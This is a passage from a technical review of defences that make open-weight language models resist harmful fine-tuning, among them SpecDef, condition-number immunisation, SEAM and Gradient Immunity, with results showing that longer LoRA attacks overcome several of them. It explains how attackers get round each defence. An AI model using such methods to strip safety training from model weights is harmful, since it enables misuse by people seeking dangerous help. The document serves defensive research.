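Rosati, Zeng and colleagues say that SpecDef offers safety, meaning protection against accidental misuse, but not security against a motivated attacker. A company might fine-tune a model on its own data and accidentally weaken the model's refusals, or reinforcement learning might reward harmful behaviour that nobody intended. A defence can help in these cases even if an expert could remove it.

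The researchers think that raising the cost of training would deter attackers with little skill or money, but not a state developing weapons. They suggest that stronger guarantees might come from hardware checks or from encryption that lets people use a model without seeing its weights.

SpecDef also blocks harmless training, which is a serious drawback even for a safeguard against accidents. It meets the condition of stability but not trainability. A developer could therefore use it only for a model that people are meant to run unchanged. Fixing this would require curvature that is high only on harmful data.

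### Condition-number immunisation

Zheng, Bai and colleagues try to give the harmful task a high condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature, while keeping κ low for other tasks. A high κ slows plain gradient descent because the steepest direction limits the learning rate, and at that rate the flattest direction needs many steps. If the curvatures are 1 and 0.01, a learning rate of 1 removes the error in the steep direction in one step, but takes 230 steps to reduce the error in the flat direction to a tenth of its initial value.

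In the simplest case, the defender controls a matrix A that turns each input x into features, and the attacker trains a linear layer on top of them. With a squared-error loss, the Hessian for that layer is

H = ASAᵀ,

where S is the average of xxᵀ over the task's inputs. The defender can choose A so that H is badly conditioned for the harmful task and well conditioned for a harmless one, but only if the two tasks have different S. If their inputs vary in the same way, the two Hessians are identical, and slowing one task also slows the other. Harmful and harmless requests to a language model may be similar enough to make this a real obstacle.

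Condition-number immunisation controls how much steeper the loss is in some directions than in others, which distance does not. However, an attacker can use an optimiser that corrects for uneven curvature, or retrain the features as well. Nguyen and colleagues' warning that a high condition number κ does not guarantee slow training also applies.

### Destroying the model or blocking its gradients

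Some defences let the attacker reach low loss on harmful data but try to make the resulting model useless. SEAM (2025) does this by training the gradient on harmful data to point away from the gradient on ordinary tasks. A small attack step with learning rate η changes the ordinary loss ℓ_c by approximately

−η‖∇ℓ_h‖‖∇ℓ_c‖ cos φ,

where ℓ_h is the harmful loss and φ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point in opposite directions, cos φ is −1, so each step that lowers the harmful loss raises the ordinary loss. SEAM also trains refusals and raises the harmful loss directly.

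SEAM controls how harmful fine-tuning affects the model's other abilities, so it could work even if a harmful optimum is close to the released weights. But the formula holds only for small steps near those weights, because the gradients change as training continues. An attacker can also try to preserve the model's abilities by adding ordinary examples to the training data.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, try to leave the attacker with no useful gradient. They insert a layer after the last transformer layer that turns the model's internal state h, written as a row of numbers, into

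O(h) = (hWhᵀ)h.

The defender fixes W so that hW and hWᵀ are zero for a chosen set of harmful examples. Every term in the gradient with respect to h contains one of these products, so no training signal from those examples reaches the earlier layers. A second added layer, the Inverse Adapter, restores the model's normal output.

The problem with the exact version is that when hW is zero, O(h) is zero too, and no later layer can recover h from it. In practice, Huang and colleagues use a threshold, blocking the gradient when hW is small enough relative to h. This also lets them block harmful examples similar to those they used to build W.

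In the reported experiments, harmful fine-tuning left attack success close to its original level in six combinations of model and dataset. The conflict between blocking harmful examples and letting safe ones through was clearer with BeaverTails.

Blocking the gradient could protect a model even when a harmful optimum is very close, because the attacker gets no direction to follow. But Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker will not remove, bypass, replace or retrain the protected component, and they consider only small attacks that use one GPU and about 100 harmful examples. Nothing enforces the first assumption in an ordinary release of weights, so the results do not show resistance to someone who controls the whole model.

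### Continuing the attacks

Zloczower and colleagues argue that many defences fail because they are designed for only a limited attack. They sorted 15 methods into "anchoring" defences, which are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, and "self-destruction" defences such as SEAM. Some of the methods protect a small region around the released weights, and others are designed around a short simulated attack, so further training can take the model beyond what the defender planned for.

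To test this, the researchers attacked Llama-2-7B-chat, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B-β with LoRA. Each attack used 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs and lasted 3,375 steps. An automatic judge called StrongREJECT scored answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for the harmful request. The researchers also measured capability as average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

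The experiment did not include SpecDef, SEAM or *Gradient Immunity*. The tested methods closest to SEAM were CTRAP and SDD. CTRAP simulates one harmful training step and trains the resulting model to output an error token on ordinary dialogue. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text, so that reversing this training is likely to damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

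Across all 72 defended runs, harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.528.

Some attacks made the model more harmful without reducing its capability. Vaccine trains refusals while disturbing the model's activations. At the highest learning rate, an attack on a Llama-2 model defended with Vaccine raised harmfulness from 0.013 to 0.393 and capability from 0.451 to 0.537. CTRAP is meant to make the model self-destruct when attacked, but on Zephyr it did so only partially. Capability fell from 0.574 to 0.501, while harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521.

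VAA, which trains refusals to withstand weight changes and focuses on the examples the model handles worst, gave more mixed results. On Qwen3 at the highest learning rate, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, but capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, leaving the attacker with a poor model. On Zephyr, harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate, but the defence reduced the model's starting capability to 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model.

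Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting only once and did not measure how far the weights moved, so the experiment doesn't establish that leaving a protected region caused the failures. They also point out that 3,375 steps is a limited attack and that VAA on Zephyr might fail with longer training.
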